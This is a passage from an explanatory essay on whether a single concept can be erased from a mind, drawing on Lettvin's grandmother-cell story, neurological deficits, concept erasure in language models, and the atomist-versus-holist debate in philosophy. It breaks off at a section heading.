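# Can a single concept be removed from a mind? Atomism, holism and the evidence from ablation

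## What it would mean to remove one concept

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind of thing, an individual or a property. Someone with the concept DOG can believe that a dog is asleep in the hall, wonder whether dogs dream, or want a dog. (Philosophers often use capitals for the concept, quotation marks for the word and plain type for the animals.) Philosophers disagree over whether a mind could lose one concept and keep all its others unchanged, because the answer depends on where concepts get their meaning. Part of the question can also be tested. Neurologists see patients who have lost some knowledge and kept the rest, and computer scientists now try to delete chosen concepts from artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots.

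### Lettvin's surgeon

The best-known removal of a single concept occurs in a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students in the late 1960s. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) prints an abridged version from a letter that Lettvin wrote to his colleague Horace Barlow in 1995.

In Lettvin's story, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a neurosurgeon in the Urals, believes that ideas are stored in particular brain cells. He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is shown from different angles, in a photograph or as a caricature. His patient is Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, whose mother is the great trouble of his life. The surgeon destroys these cells one by one and questions Portnoy when he wakes. Portnoy remembers his father but cannot say whom his father married.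 He remembers a red dress moving about the house with slippers under it, and the wonderful blintzes he ate every Thursday night, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. Lettvin explains that Portnoy can still conceive of "mother" in general, but no longer of "my mother". The surgeon then turns to "grandmother cells", a name neuroscientists have used ever since for hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one complex thing.

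Retellings differ on the date and on the number of cells. Gross himself dates the story to 1967 in his abstract and to around 1969 in his text. The later date is more likely, because Roth's novel came out in 1969 and, according to the same abstract, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski developed a similar idea "a few years earlier", in a book that was published in 1967. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, and *Grandmother cells* (2016) also give 1969. Both cell counts come from Lettvin's letter, in which the surgeon locates 18,000 neurons and a few lines later ablates "several thousand". In Zimmer's (2009) version he removes all 18,000. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, by Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch, he removes several thousand, and 18,000 is the number of neurons in Lettvin's hypothesis. Lettvin made the numbers up, so the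 discrepancy matters little.

The versions also differ on what Portnoy loses, which matters more. In the letter he still remembers the dinners and the screaming, but his mother is missing from them. In the Scientific American retelling he loses every memory of her, good and bad, which would take a different operation. The letter is also odd in that the surgeon picked cells because they fired for any mother, yet the patient keeps the general concept and loses only his own mother. Barwich notes that neuroscientists went on mentioning "my grandmother" and "a grandmother" side by side without always separating them, and that few of them knew the story's origin before the mid-1990s. The story was a joke, and by Barwich's account a mocking one, so nobody should hold Lettvin to the details, but it is very easy to lose track of what the surgery supposedly removed.

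### A cleaner instrument

Surgery would complicate the question, so this thought experiment uses a ray gun instead. The gun has a dial with one setting for each concept, and anyone it hits loses that concept and no other. Someone sets it to DOG and fires it at Anna, who keeps a spaniel.

Some of Anna's losses follow from logic alone. The thought that dogs bark has DOG as a component, so she cannot think it without DOG, and the same is true of every other belief she had about dogs as dogs. This need not count as collateral damage, meaning loss to other concepts or abilities. The dispute is about the other concepts in those beliefs, such as BARK, LEASH, WOLF and SPANIEL. SPANIEL is the hardest case, because it is unclear whether Anna can still think of the animal on her sofa as a spaniel if she can no longer think of it as a dog. Anyone who thinks she can't will also say that the dial could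 never have had a setting that removed only DOG.

An observer might mistake several other losses for the loss of Anna's concept. The easiest to mistake is the loss of the word. People with anomia have trouble producing the names of things. *Naming and Knowing Revisited* (Ungrady, Flurie and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical pattern after a stroke, in which a patient calls a dog a "doll" on one trial and names it correctly on another. The usual interpretation is that the patient's knowledge is intact but access to the word is unreliable. Someone who cannot find the word "knife" but says "you cut with it" clearly still knows a good deal about knives. People whose concepts are damaged also fail to understand the word when they hear or read it, and may fail to recognise or use the object. For this reason, *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia*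 does not call this condition anomia.

Anna might instead lose a belief. If she forgets that dogs descend from wolves, she can still think about dogs but knows less about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" only for the mental representation that refers to things in the world and that people recombine in deliberate thought. It uses "conceptions" for the information stored with it: typical features, remembered examples, bits of theory, and what the thing is for. A person who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles has a false belief about arthritis, and she must be thinking about arthritis to have that belief. If Anna lost her beliefs about dogs one at a time, it is hard to say whether she would lose the concept at some point or could keep it even after losing them all.

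Forgetting an event is another kind of loss. Anna may forget the terrier that bit her when she was six and still know what a terrier is. In 1953 a surgeon removed the hippocampus and adjoining tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., to stop his epilepsy. According to Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch in Scientific American, he could still recognise people and objects afterwards but could form no new lasting memories. Such a patient can recognise a dog and, a few hours later, have forgotten meeting it. Portnoy's case is nearly the reverse, since he remembers the events but loses one of the people in them.

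Removing a concept could also mean removing recognition, the ability to tell dogs from other things. Konorski thought that single "gnostic" neurons respond to complex things such as faces or animals and are grouped in fields. He predicted that destroying a field would leave a person unable to recognise the whole corresponding category. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that most philosophers of his day were committed to saying that such a person had lost the concept. They held that having a concept means being able to sort the things that fall under it from the things that do not, or to see that certain inferences are valid, or both. Fodor argued instead that having DOG means being able to think about dogs "as such", which requires thinking of a spaniel as a dog and not just as the thing that ruined the carpet. On his account, Anna could fail every sorting test and still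 have DOG, just as someone who has never seen or touched a dog can wonder whether dogs dream.

So the two camps would disagree about whether the gun had worked even if they agreed about everything Anna did afterwards. If she has lost DOG itself, though, the loss should affect every way she might come to think of a dog. She sees the spaniel, feels its coat and hears it bark, but none of these leads her to think that it is a dog. The word "dog" is a meaningless noise to her. She may remember that something bit her when she was six, but not that it was a dog.

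### What there is to hit

To remove a concept, a scalpel or even a ray gun has to act on something physical. Its target is a representation, an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they do not represent age to the tree. Representations also need not be concepts. The Open Encyclopedia gives the example of the sounds /r/ and /l/. English speakers hear a sharp difference between them and so sort them into categories, without needing a concept of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought. A cell that fires for dogs might likewise help to categorize them without being part of a concept of dogs.

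Neuroscientists do not all use "representation" so strictly. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery defended their finding that researchers' use of the word is confused and unclear. They have since suggested that this looseness may be harmless and may even help different disciplines talk to one another. It does cause a problem for removing concepts, because if "represents dogs" means only "fires when a dog appears", then destroying the cells that represent dogs might not affect anybody's ability to think about dogs.

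Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, as ink does on a page, from its content, which is what it represents. The vehicle of Anna's DOG is some pattern of nerve cells or their activity, and its content is dogs. In every removal experiment, the experimenter interferes with a vehicle and then makes a claim about content. That claim may not follow, because two vehicles may carry the same content, in which case destroying one changes little. Gross points out that if many grandmother cells respond to the same grandmother, a person could lose one or two of them and still recognise her.

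The size of the gap depends on how concepts are stored. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers defends the idea that single neurons code for familiar people, objects and words, which is the purest form of local storage. He describes a rival view, distributed storage, in which each neuron helps to represent many categories and only the pattern over many neurons identifies one. Zimmer compares distributed storage to a football crowd that makes huge pictures by holding up coloured squares. One spectator may hold up the same red square for a flag and for a face, so nobody could tell from him alone which picture the crowd was making.

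People often confuse how many cells a concept occupies with whether other concepts use the same cells. Whether a surgeon can remove one concept without damaging others depends mostly on the sharing. Portnoy's concept of his mother took up thousands of neurons, but they did nothing else, so removing them was laborious but harmless. If each neuron had also served his concepts of his father, blintzes and the Thursday-night table, even a perfectly precise surgeon would have damaged those too. Such sharing, whether between two concepts or two areas of knowledge, is called entanglement. Based on their recordings from single human neurons, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch favour a middle position in which a fairly small group of cells serves each concept and closely related concepts share some cells. If they are right, it might be quite easy to remove DOG without damaging TEASPOON, but very hard to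 do so without damaging WOLF.

In ablation, an experimenter destroys, silences or replaces the activity of a chosen part of a system, living or artificial, and looks for what changes. The term is broader than "lesion", which means damage to brain tissue from illness, injury or experiment. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions* credits the French physician Pierre Flourens with an early use of ablation, to test Franz Gall's claim that different mental faculties occupy different regions of the brain. Animals lost coordination and balance when Flourens removed the cerebellum, and movement and judgement when he removed the cerebrum. Smaller lesions produced no specific deficits, so he concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the whole cerebrum. But his instruments were too coarse to make precise lesions, and he could have missed finer divisions. Experimenters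 still have this worry whenever an ablation produces no specific deficit.

### Three tests of a removal

Researchers who delete concepts from language models have had to decide how to check whether a removal worked. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a method for erasing concepts such as Harry Potter or guns from a model's parameters, judges the outcome by efficacy, specificity, coherence and robustness. These criteria also apply to brains if coherence counts as part of specificity and robustness means durability. A removal has efficacy if the target concept is gone, specificity if the rest is unharmed, and durability if the target does not easily return.

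Efficacy is hard to establish because a patient who wrongly says "doll" may still have the whole concept, and one who answers correctly may have very little of it. In the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, an illness that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, a person may know only that a hummingbird is a living thing. *Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia* warns clinicians not to mistake partial knowledge for intact knowledge. On the theory it reports, patients lose a concept's specific attributes first, then its general ones, and finally the concept itself. If so, there may be a long stretch during which the question of whether a patient has the concept DOG has no definite answer.

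Artificial networks raise the same difficulty. A researcher can find features (patterns of internal activity) in a model that are associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying them makes the model mention the bridge more, and suppressing them makes it mention the bridge less. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* points out that this does not show whether the researcher has found all such features, or whether suppressing them has removed the model's ability to represent the bridge at all. In a person or a network, failure to mention something is weak evidence that the concept is gone. The tester needs to test for the concept in as many ways as possible, using pictures, sounds, descriptions, drawings, and for Anna perhaps a choice between a dog lead and a skipping rope when the spaniel wants to go out.

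How specific a deficit appears depends heavily on which concepts are tested. *Frontotemporal dementias* describes patients with semantic dementia who can name a cat, a dog and a horse but call a tiger a cat and a zebra a horse. A tester who showed them only pictures of pets and farm animals would find nothing wrong. After an attempt to remove DOG, the informative probes are WOLF, FOX and SPANIEL, and a perfect score on kitchen utensils is almost no evidence that only DOG was removed.

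Testing whether a removal is durable takes time and deliberate attempts to bring the concept back. The essay *Truly Part Of You* asks readers whether they could rebuild a piece of knowledge from what was left if it vanished from their minds. Its author expects to be able to work out how to calculate a right triangle's longest side from the other two, given the rest of mathematics and a hint that it is calculable. Losing the notion of proof would be a deeper deletion and much harder to recover from. If Anna can work out a concept again over a weekend, its removal was not durable, however thoroughly the gun erased it on Friday.

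A removal can pass any of these tests and fail another. If a small stroke permanently removes the word "dog" from Anna's vocabulary and does no other harm, the result is specific and lasting, but it has no efficacy as a removal of DOG, because she still knows what kind of animal is on her sofa. A large lesion that removes DOG along with every other animal concept has efficacy but no specificity. A drug that silenced only the right cells for an hour would have both, but its effect would not last.

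### Where the views part

Lettvin's surgeon assumed that a single concept has a separate part that can be removed, which a defender of fully distributed storage denies. *Grandmother cells* found no reported case of a person losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object, and counts this as evidence against dedicated cells. The absence deserves some weight, though perhaps less than it first appears to, because strokes and infections destroy tissue indiscriminately and would hardly ever destroy only the few thousand scattered neurons dedicated to one grandmother.

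Atomists and holists disagree about whether removing one concept changes the content of others. Atomists hold that what a concept means does not depend on its relations to other concepts. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content (2020)* sets out a version on which the content of DOG depends only on a lawful causal connection between dogs and the concept, whichever other concepts help sustain that connection. On this view, if DOG were removed from Anna's mind, WOLF would still mean wolves, and she would merely lose a few beliefs that involved both concepts. Holists hold that the meaning of each concept depends on all or very many of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* states the view for words, saying that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. Molecularists hold that only a limited set of relations matters, so removing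 DOG might also remove SPANIEL but leave TEASPOON intact. Settling the anatomy would not end the disagreement, because a holist could accept that every concept has its own cells and still deny that one can be removed alone, while an atomist could accept that the cells are too entangled to separate and attribute the damage to WOLF to imprecise surgery.

Anna still has WOLF, PET and BARK, a lead by the door and a hairy animal that wants feeding, and from these she may form a concept that she uses as she once used DOG. Whether that would be DOG again or a substitute depends on what makes a concept the one it is, which is what atomists and holists disagree about. An experimenter can measure how quickly she forms it. If one hint is enough, the gun probably hid DOG or blocked her access to it. If she needs as long as a small child does with a first picture book, the case that the gun removed it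 is much stronger.

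## The atomist view: one concept can go and the rest stay

For an atomist, whether the concept Anna forms after the shot means what DOG meant depends on which things in the world the new concept tracks. If it tracks dogs in the right way, it means dogs, even if most of what Anna now believes about them is different or wrong. Jerry Fodor worked this view out in great detail. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, divides Fodor's version, informational atomism, into two claims. The first is that a concept gets its content entirely from lawful relations between the mind and the world. The second is that the concepts people express with single words, such as DOG, have no smaller concepts inside them.

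Fodor also assumes that a concept is a mental symbol, something like a word in a private code in which people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, some philosophers instead identify the concept CAT with an ability, such as telling cats from other things, and others with an abstract object that a thinker grasps. A ray gun could in principle destroy a mental symbol, but it could at most stop Anna from grasping an abstract object.

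### A law between dogs and a symbol

Whenever Anna thinks about dogs, her symbol for them becomes active. On the crudest version of the theory, this symbol means dogs because dogs reliably activate it. But other things activate it too. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, imagine someone who glimpses a fox on a dark night and takes it for a dog running past the car. If foxes in the dark reliably have this effect, the crude theory implies that the symbol means "dog or fox" and that the person has made no mistake. Thoughts can also reliably activate a symbol without being what it means. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, points out that thinking about fur may reliably lead someone to think about cats, yet nobody supposes that CAT means thoughts of fur.

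Fodor's remedy is a condition he calls asymmetric dependence. In the driver's case, one law is that dogs activate her symbol, and another is that foxes in the dark do. If dogs did not activate it, foxes wouldn't either, because they activate it only by looking like dogs. If better headlights stopped foxes from activating it, dogs still would. The fox law therefore depends on the dog law but not the reverse, which is why the symbol means dogs. Margolis considers this the most plausible atomist theory available but does not think it is entirely correct. Other atomists use a different condition, for instance that a concept means whatever would activate it in ideal circumstances. None of these conditions requires Anna to have any other particular concept.

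Margolis compares concepts to files. Each file has a label, which determines what the file is about, and contents, which are its owner's beliefs. On most theories the label depends on the contents, so a file is the cat file because it contains information about fur and whiskers. On Fodor's theory the label depends on what the file is connected to in the world. Anna's dog file would remain her dog file even if somebody rewrote every page, as long as dogs still activated it.

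This is awkward for anyone who wants to test the gun, because on the atomist view almost everything an experimenter can measure about Anna's DOG is incidental to DOG. People judge robins to be more typical birds than chickens, for example, and they agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. Psychologists have found many such effects, and an atomist has to attribute all of them to the contents of the file. Margolis and Laurence find this unsettling. They suggest that a concept has both an atomic core, which fixes what it refers to, and a prototype, a store of typical features that explains the speed and typicality effects. On their account, an injury could erase Anna's whole picture of a typical dog and leave the core of DOG in place.

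### Sorting and inferring

Fodor's opponents think that having a concept involves being able to sort things or draw inferences with it. If they are right, the gun can do much less. For example, if having DOG requires being ready to infer that a dog is an animal, nobody can lose ANIMAL and keep DOG.

Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, asks his opponents which inferences they mean. If they answer "all of them", they are holists, and he replies that no two people would then share a concept, since everybody has some odd beliefs about everything. If they answer "some of them", they are molecularists and must explain what separates the inferences that belong to the meaning of DOG (that dogs are animals, perhaps) from those that merely report facts (that dogs like sausages). Philosophers call the first sort analytic, and Fodor complains that nobody has explained what would make an inference analytic.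 Even the safest-looking examples are open to doubt. Margolis and Laurence repeat Hilary Putnam's suggestion that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. If ANIMAL were part of the meaning of CAT, nobody could discover this, yet it seems that somebody could.

A molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch" (Block 1996, *Holism, Mental and Semantic*). Such a molecularist should expect a shot that removes CATCH to damage CHASE, and Fodor should not. Fodor's argument doesn't settle who is right, because it relies on his opponents' failure so far to draw a line, and they may yet draw one. Horsey, who otherwise follows Fodor, thinks psychology can supply it. Whether Anna's mind contains a built-in rule that takes her from one thought to the other is a fact about Anna, even if no philosopher can discover it by reflection alone.

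Fodor's argument about sorting starts from how concepts combine. Anyone who can think BROWN and can think COW can think BROWN COW. If concepts consisted partly of abilities to recognise things, those abilities would have to combine in the same way, and Fodor argues that they don't. His example is an imaginary night-flying bluebird. Blue things are best recognised in daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to recognise this bird might be by a song it sings after dark. A person could be excellent at spotting blue things and night-fliers but hopeless at spotting night-flying bluebirds, and still have no trouble thinking about night-flying bluebirds.

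Fodor also accuses his opponents of arguing in a circle. Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept BARKER but not DOG could still sort dogs from everything else perfectly. To show that she has DOG, she must sort the animals as dogs, which she can do only if she already has DOG. Fodor makes the same complaint about inference. Someone might accept "p and q" exactly when they accept both halves, but only by reflex or because of a rare disease. Their behaviour shows that they have the concept AND only if they accept the sentence because they understand it.

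The circularity argument is useful to anyone testing the gun because it explains why a perfect score on a picture-sorting test does not prove that Anna still has DOG. It is weaker as a case for atomism. Fodor says he has not shown that atomism is true, only that its competitors are in bad shape. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, makes the charge of circularity against Fodor too. If God kept giving someone the ability to think about a thing but withheld the concept of it, that person would pass Fodor's test without having the concept. Fodor could require that the ability come from having the concept, but then he would be using the notion he set out to explain.

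The theory fits some concepts much less well than DOG. Nothing in the world activates AND the way dogs activate DOG, and Horsey argues that the rules of inference for AND must be part of its content. He adds that no principled line separates logical concepts from the rest, so the same may be true of other concepts. BUYING and SELLING are also hard for the theory, because every purchase is a sale and so the same events activate both concepts. Margolis and Laurence say that the natural way to tell the two apart is by the inferences that go with them, and they are not sure that atomists have another way. An atomist ought to predict that the gun could remove BUYING and leave SELLING as it was, but it is hard to imagine what Anna would be like afterwards.

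### Nine thoughts, less three

To picture the atomist's prediction for DOG, suppose Anna has only three concepts for subjects (DOG, WOLF and CAT) and three for what they do (SLEEP, BITE and SWIM). She can then think nine simple thoughts.

| | SLEEP | BITE | SWIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | dogs sleep | dogs bite | dogs swim |
| WOLF | wolves sleep | wolves bite | wolves swim |
| CAT | cats sleep | cats bite | cats swim |

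A shot that removes DOG takes away the three thoughts in the top row and leaves the other six. These are thoughts that Anna can entertain, whether or not she believes them, so she loses any opinion about whether dogs swim and also the ability to wonder about it. An atomist and a holist can agree that the three thoughts are gone, but they disagree about the remaining six. The atomist expects each to keep exactly the same content, while the holist expects the thought that wolves bite to have changed, because WOLF has lost a neighbouring concept.

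The whole row goes because of what the philosopher Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint. *The Generality of Particular Thought* states it in two parts. A person who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, that *a* is *H* and so on, for some reasonable range of properties. She must also be able to think that *b* is *F* and that *c* is *F*, for some reasonable range of things. By the first part, if Anna can still think that dogs sleep, and still has BITE and SWIM, she can also think that dogs bite and that dogs swim. So either all three thoughts go or none does. If she could no longer think that dogs swim but could still think that dogs sleep and that cats swim, the gun would not have removed DOG. It might have destroyed a belief, or some habit of combining DOG with SWIM.

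That would be a useful test if the constraint held without exception. *The Generality of Particular Thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends only a weaker one. If thinkers can already have gaps in their tables, a gap after the shot is weaker evidence, and a tester would need to know which thoughts Anna could have before the shot.

Removing a concept eliminates more thoughts if the concept can fill more than one place in a thought. With CHASE and the same three animals, Anna can think nine thoughts about what chases what, if each animal may also chase its own kind. Removing DOG eliminates five of them, because dogs do the chasing in three and are chased in three, and the thought that dogs chase dogs is in both groups. With *n* animal concepts, removing one eliminates 2*n* − 1 of the *n*² thoughts. A mind with a thousand animal concepts would lose 1,999 of its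 million chasing thoughts, or about 0.2 per cent, so the share lost is small in a mind with many such concepts.

Removing DOG also removes the concepts built from it. Margolis and Laurence give BROWN DOG as an uncontroversial example of a complex concept, made of BROWN and DOG and true of whatever is both. If DOG goes, BROWN DOG goes too, but BROWN stays. On this view, nobody could remove BROWN DOG alone, because anyone who still had both parts and the ability to combine them could make it again at once. The dial can therefore have settings only for concepts without parts. Atomists distinguish WATER from H2O by saying that H2O contains HYDROGEN, so a shot that removed HYDROGEN would also remove H2O but leave WATER.

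Whether Anna keeps SPANIEL depends on whether it contains DOG. On the traditional theory of concepts it probably does, since "spaniel" seems definable as "a dog of such-and-such a breed". Fodor thinks that very few single-word concepts have parts. He sees no reason to believe even that BACHELOR contains UNMARRIED, and an atomist can say the same about SPANIEL and DOG. Anna would then still think of the animal on her sofa as a spaniel, but she could not think that spaniels are dogs.

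Fodor's main evidence is that definitions keep failing. Horsey retells Fodor's attack on the definition of "paint" as "cover a surface with paint". When a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, it has not painted them. Adding that an agent must intend the covering doesn't help, because Michelangelo meant to cover his brush with paint when he dipped it in the pot, but he was not painting his brush. Some experimental results also favour Fodor. If CONVINCE contained BELIEVE, people should find it harder to process than BELIEVE alone, but according to Margolis and Laurence no laboratory has shown this, though they concede that the experiments may not be sensitive enough. SPANIEL looks much easier to define than "paint", so the evidence about verbs does not automatically apply to it.

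### Down to one concept

Suppose that someone keeps firing at Anna, changing the dial setting each time, until DOG is the only concept she has left. Fodor and Ernest Lepore used the possibility of such a mind to distinguish atomism from its rivals. On their distinction, as *Reference and Naturalism* (Bilgrami, 1998) reports it, an atomist holds that it is possible for a thinker to have just one belief-content or meaning. Fodor called the denial of this claim "anatomism", and he thought that anyone who accepted anatomism would end up a holist.

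With only the concept of a dog, Anna could not think that dogs sleep, or even that this is a dog, if that takes a further concept for "this". A one-concept mind is impossible if the Generality Constraint requires every thinker to have a reasonable range of other concepts, and trivially satisfies the constraint if it covers only the concepts a thinker already has. But Fodor's claim is about where meaning comes from, and on his theory Anna's last symbol would mean dogs as long as dogs could still activate it. Whether dogs could activate it in a mind with nothing else in it is a separate question.

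### What keeps DOG attached to dogs

People can't sense protons directly, so protons can make a physicist think PROTON only because she knows enough physics to tell from an experiment that one is present. Margolis calls whatever keeps a concept connected to its object a sustaining mechanism. The physicist's mechanism is a theory. For ordinary kinds such as dogs, it may be a memory of what typical dogs look like, along with a readiness to count anything with the same hidden nature as a dog. For some simple perceptual responses, it may be biological and involve no beliefs. A mind reduced to one concept would need a mechanism of this last kind, so it might manage to keep a response to a colour but could hardly keep PROTON.

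Fodor accepts that beliefs usually help link a concept to the things that activate it, but he denies that they are part of its meaning. Two physicists with different theories and different instruments can both have the concept PROTON, as long as protons activate it in each of them.

Given this concession, if a shot from the gun removed enough of the physicist's other concepts, her PROTON symbol would survive, but protons would no longer activate it, and by Fodor's own theory it would stop meaning protons. The same could happen to Anna if she has never met a wolf and would recognise one only as a big wild dog. Removing DOG would destroy the description she relies on, and wolves might no longer activate WOLF. WOLF would go on meaning wolves only if something else kept it connected to them.

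Atomists reply that a concept can depend on something causally without depending on it for its meaning. Cutting off the blood supply to Anna's brain would end all her concepts, but nobody concludes that DOG is partly about blood. Some mechanism has to connect the symbol to dogs, but no particular mechanism is required. Anna could lose the ability to recognize dogs by their bark, then by smell, then by sight, and her concept would keep the same meaning until the last connection to dogs failed.

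Over a series of deletions, the atomist expects the meaning of DOG to stay the same and then fail, while the holist expects it to shift a little each time. But a tester would see Anna get steadily worse at recognising dogs in either case, because she would have less and less left to recognise them by. The reply is sound, but it makes atomism very hard to refute by ablation. If neurologists found that patients always lost DOG and WOLF together, an atomist could say that each had been helping to sustain the other.

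Bilgrami raises a different objection, which affects what an experimenter should target. He uses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to an ugly part of London without realising that it is the same city and decides that "London" is not pretty. If a concept's content is only what it refers to, Pierre has contradicted himself, yet his logic is sound. Fodor answers that Pierre has two symbols for one city. A gun could then remove one and leave the other, and a setting marked only "the city of London" would not specify which. But Bilgrami asks how anyone is to count the symbols. Someone may hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman without ever realising that they are the same man. There is only one name in this case, so the reason for saying that he has two symbols is that he fails to draw the obvious inferences.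 If inferences determine how many symbols a person has, Fodor's theory depends on the relations between thoughts that he tried to exclude from it.

### Content outside the head

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still think about elms because he was prepared to rely on people who know the difference. Margolis treats this reliance as another sustaining mechanism, and it might let Anna keep WOLF after she loses DOG. She may have no idea what a wolf looks like, but if she is willing to take a zookeeper's word for it, her concept can stay connected to wolves through the zookeeper, and its content would then depend partly on what the zookeeper knows.

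For some concepts, physical surroundings matter as well. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (Ball, 2007) revisits Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like this one except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. His duplicate on Twin Earth has had exactly the same experiences. Each says "Water is wet", but Oscar's belief is about water and his twin's is about XYZ. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, and Fodor's atomism is one version of it.

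A gun that acts on the head removes a concept's vehicle. If someone sets it to WATER and shoots Oscar and his twin, it destroys the same structure in each. But Oscar loses WATER and his twin loses a concept of XYZ, so the setting is correct only for Oscar.

It might also be possible to remove a concept's content without changing anything in the person's head. Moving Anna to a planet without dogs would probably not remove the content of her concept of dogs, because Fodor's law concerns what dogs would activate if there were any. Margolis and Laurence think it plausible that such a law can hold even when nothing of the kind exists. Ball argues that a person can have a concept of a kind of thing without having met one. He repeats Colin McGinn's example of chemists on a planet where hydrogen and oxygen never combine, who could still work out that H2O is possible and so acquire the concept H2O.

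Putnam's ELM is more vulnerable. Suppose everyone who can tell elms from beeches dies and leaves no books on the subject. If his concept gets its content from a working connection to elms, it has now lost that content, though nothing in his brain has changed. Kripke's account implies the opposite. He traces the reference of a word like "gold" back through a chain of speakers to the occasion when someone first named the substance, and the experts' deaths do not change that history. Atomists can take either side, because some think a present causal relation fixes content and others think a historical one does. A brain scan could not decide between them, since Putnam's brain would be the same either way.

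## The holist view: removing one concept changes the others

A holist would say that the shot changed Anna's concept WOLF, even if wolves still activate it exactly as they did before. Part of what made it WOLF was its place among her other thoughts, and one of the concepts closest to it is now gone. Philosophers have reached this view by several routes, and the best known starts from a claim about evidence by the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

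### From testing to meaning

Suppose a vet suspects that Anna's spaniel is deaf. She claps behind its head and it doesn't turn round. This is evidence of deafness only if the dog was awake and not distracted, the clap was loud enough, and spaniels usually turn towards a noise. If the dog does turn round, the vet can keep her suspicion by supposing that it felt a draught. Either way, she is testing the sentence "the spaniel is deaf" together with many others. Quine thought the same was true of every claim about the world. We test such claims against experience, in a phrase of his that Block quotes, "not individually but only as a corporate body". This body includes theories, assumptions about the experiment, and even logic and mathematics, and a scientist with an unexpected result could in principle give up any of them.

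This is a claim about evidence, and it does not yet mention meaning. To get further, the argument needs a premise from the logical positivists, a movement of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that the meaning of a sentence is the method of testing it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The meaning of a sentence is its method of testing.
2. No sentence has a method of testing of its own, because people can test it only along with much else that they believe.
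3. So no sentence has a meaning of its own.

Block compares asking what a sentence means on its own to asking what "of" means outside any phrase. The argument extends from sentences to concepts. If the content of WOLF is whatever it contributes to thoughts such as "wolves howl", and the content of those thoughts depends on Anna's other beliefs, then the content of WOLF depends on those beliefs too.

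The weak point is the positivists' premise, which links meaning to testing. The sentence "Wolves lived in this valley ten thousand years ago" seems to have kept its meaning when the chemist Willard Libby and his colleagues developed radiocarbon dating, although the method of testing it changed a good deal. Linking meaning to testing also doesn't lead everyone to holism. According to Bilgrami, the British philosopher Michael Dummett rejected holism because of a roughly similar doctrine.

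An atomist who rejects the premise can still accept everything Quine said about evidence, and Fodor accepted nearly all of it. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, reports Fodor's view that anything people know may turn out to be relevant when they decide what to believe. Fodor concluded that nobody understood how a computer could use its knowledge this way, but he did not conclude that every concept gets its meaning from all the others.

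Another argument for holism comes from physics and does not depend on positivism. Block points out that students do not learn FORCE, MASS, MOMENTUM and KINETIC ENERGY by defining each in terms they already understand, because no such definitions exist. They learn all four together, along with ways of solving problems. Momentum is mass times velocity, and kinetic energy is half the mass times the velocity squared, so removing MASS from a physicist's mind could hardly leave the other three unchanged. Holism is most convincing here, but these concepts are unusually interdependent, and it is much less obvious that concepts like DOG and TEASPOON depend on others in this way.

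Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, can also lead to holism. Suppose that pain makes one person say "damn" and another, who disapproves of swearing, say "darn". A complete theory of the mind has to include this difference, so their pains have different functions. Their desires to avoid pain then differ too, and so do the beliefs that interact with those desires, until the two people share no mental states. One reply is that a theory could leave out such a small difference, but Block objects that after years of discussion nobody has said which causes and effects of pain should be left out.

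### What the dog thinks about the tree

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a belief about a thing needs many other beliefs about that thing. In his 1982 essay *Rational Animals* he borrows an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves up a nearby maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But to think of anything as a tree, Davidson says, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular belief is required, but if the dog has none of them, there is no reason to say that its belief is about a tree and not, say, about a tall thing that cats go up.

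An atomist will answer that Davidson has described what an observer needs before attributing a belief about trees to the dog, and that the dog might have such a belief whether or not anybody could tell. Davidson would reject this distinction because he held that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything about what someone believes. If even that interpreter had no reason to choose TREE, it would not be a fact that the dog had a belief about trees.

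Even if Davidson is right, his argument does not show that losing DOG would change WOLF. Anna may still believe that wolves howl, hunt in packs, live in forests and frighten sheep, and these beliefs are enough for her to keep the concept WOLF. Since no particular belief is required, she can do without the belief that wolves are related to dogs. But if someone also removed HOWL, PACK, FOREST and SHEEP, at some point her remaining thoughts would no longer be about wolves. Davidson does not say how many beliefs she needs.

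### A brother in Cleveland

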